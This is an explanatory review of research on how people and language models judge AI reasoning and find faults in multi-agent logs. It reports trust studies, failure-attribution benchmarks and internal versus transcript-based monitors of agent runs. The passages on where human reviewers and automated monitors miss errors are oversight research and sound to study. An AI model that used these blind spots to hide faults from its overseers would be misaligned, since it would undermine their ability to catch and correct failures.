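Language-model agents display sentences instead of scores, and people may find a well-written explanation convincing even when the answer is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. The participants were 125 high school graduates who knew the subjects but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

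| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning led people to accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. For full reasoning, this doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades people without informing them. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since people who saw it accepted more right and wrong answers. Arguments for and against seem most useful when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so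 differences of a few points may be chance.

People were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. Their judgements were right 56% of the time when they found the full reasoning helpful, compared with 67% when they did not. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar pattern when researchers controlled the errors in the reasoning. Higher trust was associated with missed errors, and people seldom noticed omitted steps. This is worrying for agent logs, where the fault may be an omission, like the loyalty card missing from the travel agent's log.

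Dividing the reasoning into labelled parts doesn't necessarily help either. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats and planted an error in some of them. Four of the formats are most relevant here:

| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Located the planted error | False alarms on sound reasoning |
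|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Subquestions in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The plan format looks most like the log of an agent with a planner. People liked it best, but they located far fewer errors in it than in ordinary steps. The false alarms are weaker evidence, because each person judged one problem in each format. A rate of 7.7% probably means 2 false alarms in 26 judgements, and 19.2% means 5 in 26. The type and position of the planted errors may also have made some formats harder than others.

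Longer reasoning has its own problems. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained of wordiness, abrupt jumps and too few ways to check a step. Developers may still prefer reasoning that people struggle to follow, because training on it can improve a model's results. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four models on different kinds of reasoning. Three of the models performed best when trained on DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning, but 100 human raters found that kind the hardest to understand.

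### Finding the step that went wrong

When a team of agents fails, engineers need to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for testing whether language models can work this out from the logs. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems on tasks such as finding information on the web. People designed one of the systems by hand, and an algorithm generated the other 126.

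Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose the travel agent's planner searches July instead of June at step 4, and the checker approves the booking at step 9. If correcting the search would have led to a valid booking, the right answer is "planner, step 4", even though the checker also made a mistake.

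Three experts labelled the runs. GPT-4o then read each log in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. These are averages over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
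| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

GPT-4o identified the agent responsible for the fault about half the time but was barely better than chance at finding the step where the fault occurred. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

Newer systems do considerably better. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (2026), Su, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model together with the program around it. On the hand-designed system's runs, it named the right agent 68.4% of the time and the right step 29.3% of the time. On the algorithm-generated runs, the best published result for the step is about 52%. Results also vary widely between datasets. In the paper's comparison, the best score for the step was 72.4% on Who&When Pro and 38.4% on TraceElephant, both newer benchmarks. The paper mainly compares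 open models with systems built on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so the strongest current models may do better.

A high score for locating failures doesn't always mean that a system has used what is in the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that often failed by giving up. On three of their five sets of runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading the log's content. When they replayed 596 failures, only 66 contained a step that had put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the "decisive step" was the point where the agent gave up. Rules that ignore the log's content score only 12% and 16% on the two parts of Who&When, so the best newer systems there must be using information from the logs.

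Human accuracy is hard to measure because people's judgements usually serve as the right answers, but their disagreements give some idea of the difficulty. The Who&When experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled the same 110 runs by coding agents, and in 24 of them no two chose the same step. Annotators agreed more often in *CodeTracer* (2026), where they had a reference solution and could rerun the software. Their kappa was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some failures may also have several defensible causes, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues.

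*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) comes closest to providing a human baseline. It had one person with a software background and Claude Opus 5.5 label mistakes in the same 40 runs, then compared their labels with estimates of the agent's chance of success at each point in the run. Both readers avoided flagging successful runs, but most of their labels fell where the agent's chances had already dropped or weren't changing. Opus found no mistake in 11 of the 30 failed runs. It placed only one label inside the stretch that decided the outcome, and most of its other labels came too late.

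### Who reads all the logs

The Who&When experts spent 84 hours on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and they already knew that every run had failed. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs by coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps. Reading them at the same pace would take one person about 20 working weeks. The researchers instead had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels and two people check each draft. The two checkers agreed closely, but reading the same draft may have biased them in the same direction.

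A company whose agents complete thousands of tasks a day has to use software to review most of them. Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model, Mistral-24B, whether each of 660 customer-service runs had failed. It labeled 99% of them failures. Only 64 had succeeded, but the model's confidence was no higher for the failures than for the successes. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful conversation could end with the same polite sentence as a failed one. A program that checks the database would distinguish successes from failures even when the conversations look alike.

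Given one failed run and one successful run, a monitor that used the agent's internal activity ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79% of the time, compared with 64% for a monitor that used the transcript's length and 55% for one that measured how unusual the text was. For failures without an error message from a tool, the internal monitor's figure fell to 62%. These agents were small, older models, but the result gives overseers a reason to monitor a network directly even when they have a readable log. The monitor doesn't identify what went wrong, so somebody still has to investigate.

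False alarms add to the time reviewers spend reading. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 fail, and the monitor flags 10% of the successful ones. By Naagarajan and Streif's figures, it would catch six of the 10 failures and raise about 99 false alarms. If a reviewer spent 27 minutes on each alert, finding each failure would take about eight hours of reading.

### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies directly tests whether people find faults faster in a modular system than in an end-to-end one. Hu and colleagues compared two networks that both displayed their steps, and no group worked without a display. Furby and colleagues hid the concepts from some players, but all players worked with the same concept bottleneck model. Who&When contains only teams of agents, so it can't show whether failures on the same tasks would be easier to trace in a single agent, where engineers would only have to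 find the step.

None of the studies compared people reading module outputs with people using attribution graphs or similar tools on an end-to-end network. They also didn't track repairs. Furby's participants corrected one case at a time, which left the model just as likely to make the same mistake on the next patient.

A fair test could use two AI travel agents that are equally good at booking trips, one built from four modules and the other from a single model in a simple loop. Researchers would plant the same faults in both, such as a search in the wrong month or a budget that has no effect. They would then measure how long people took to find and repair each fault, and run the repaired agents on new requests.
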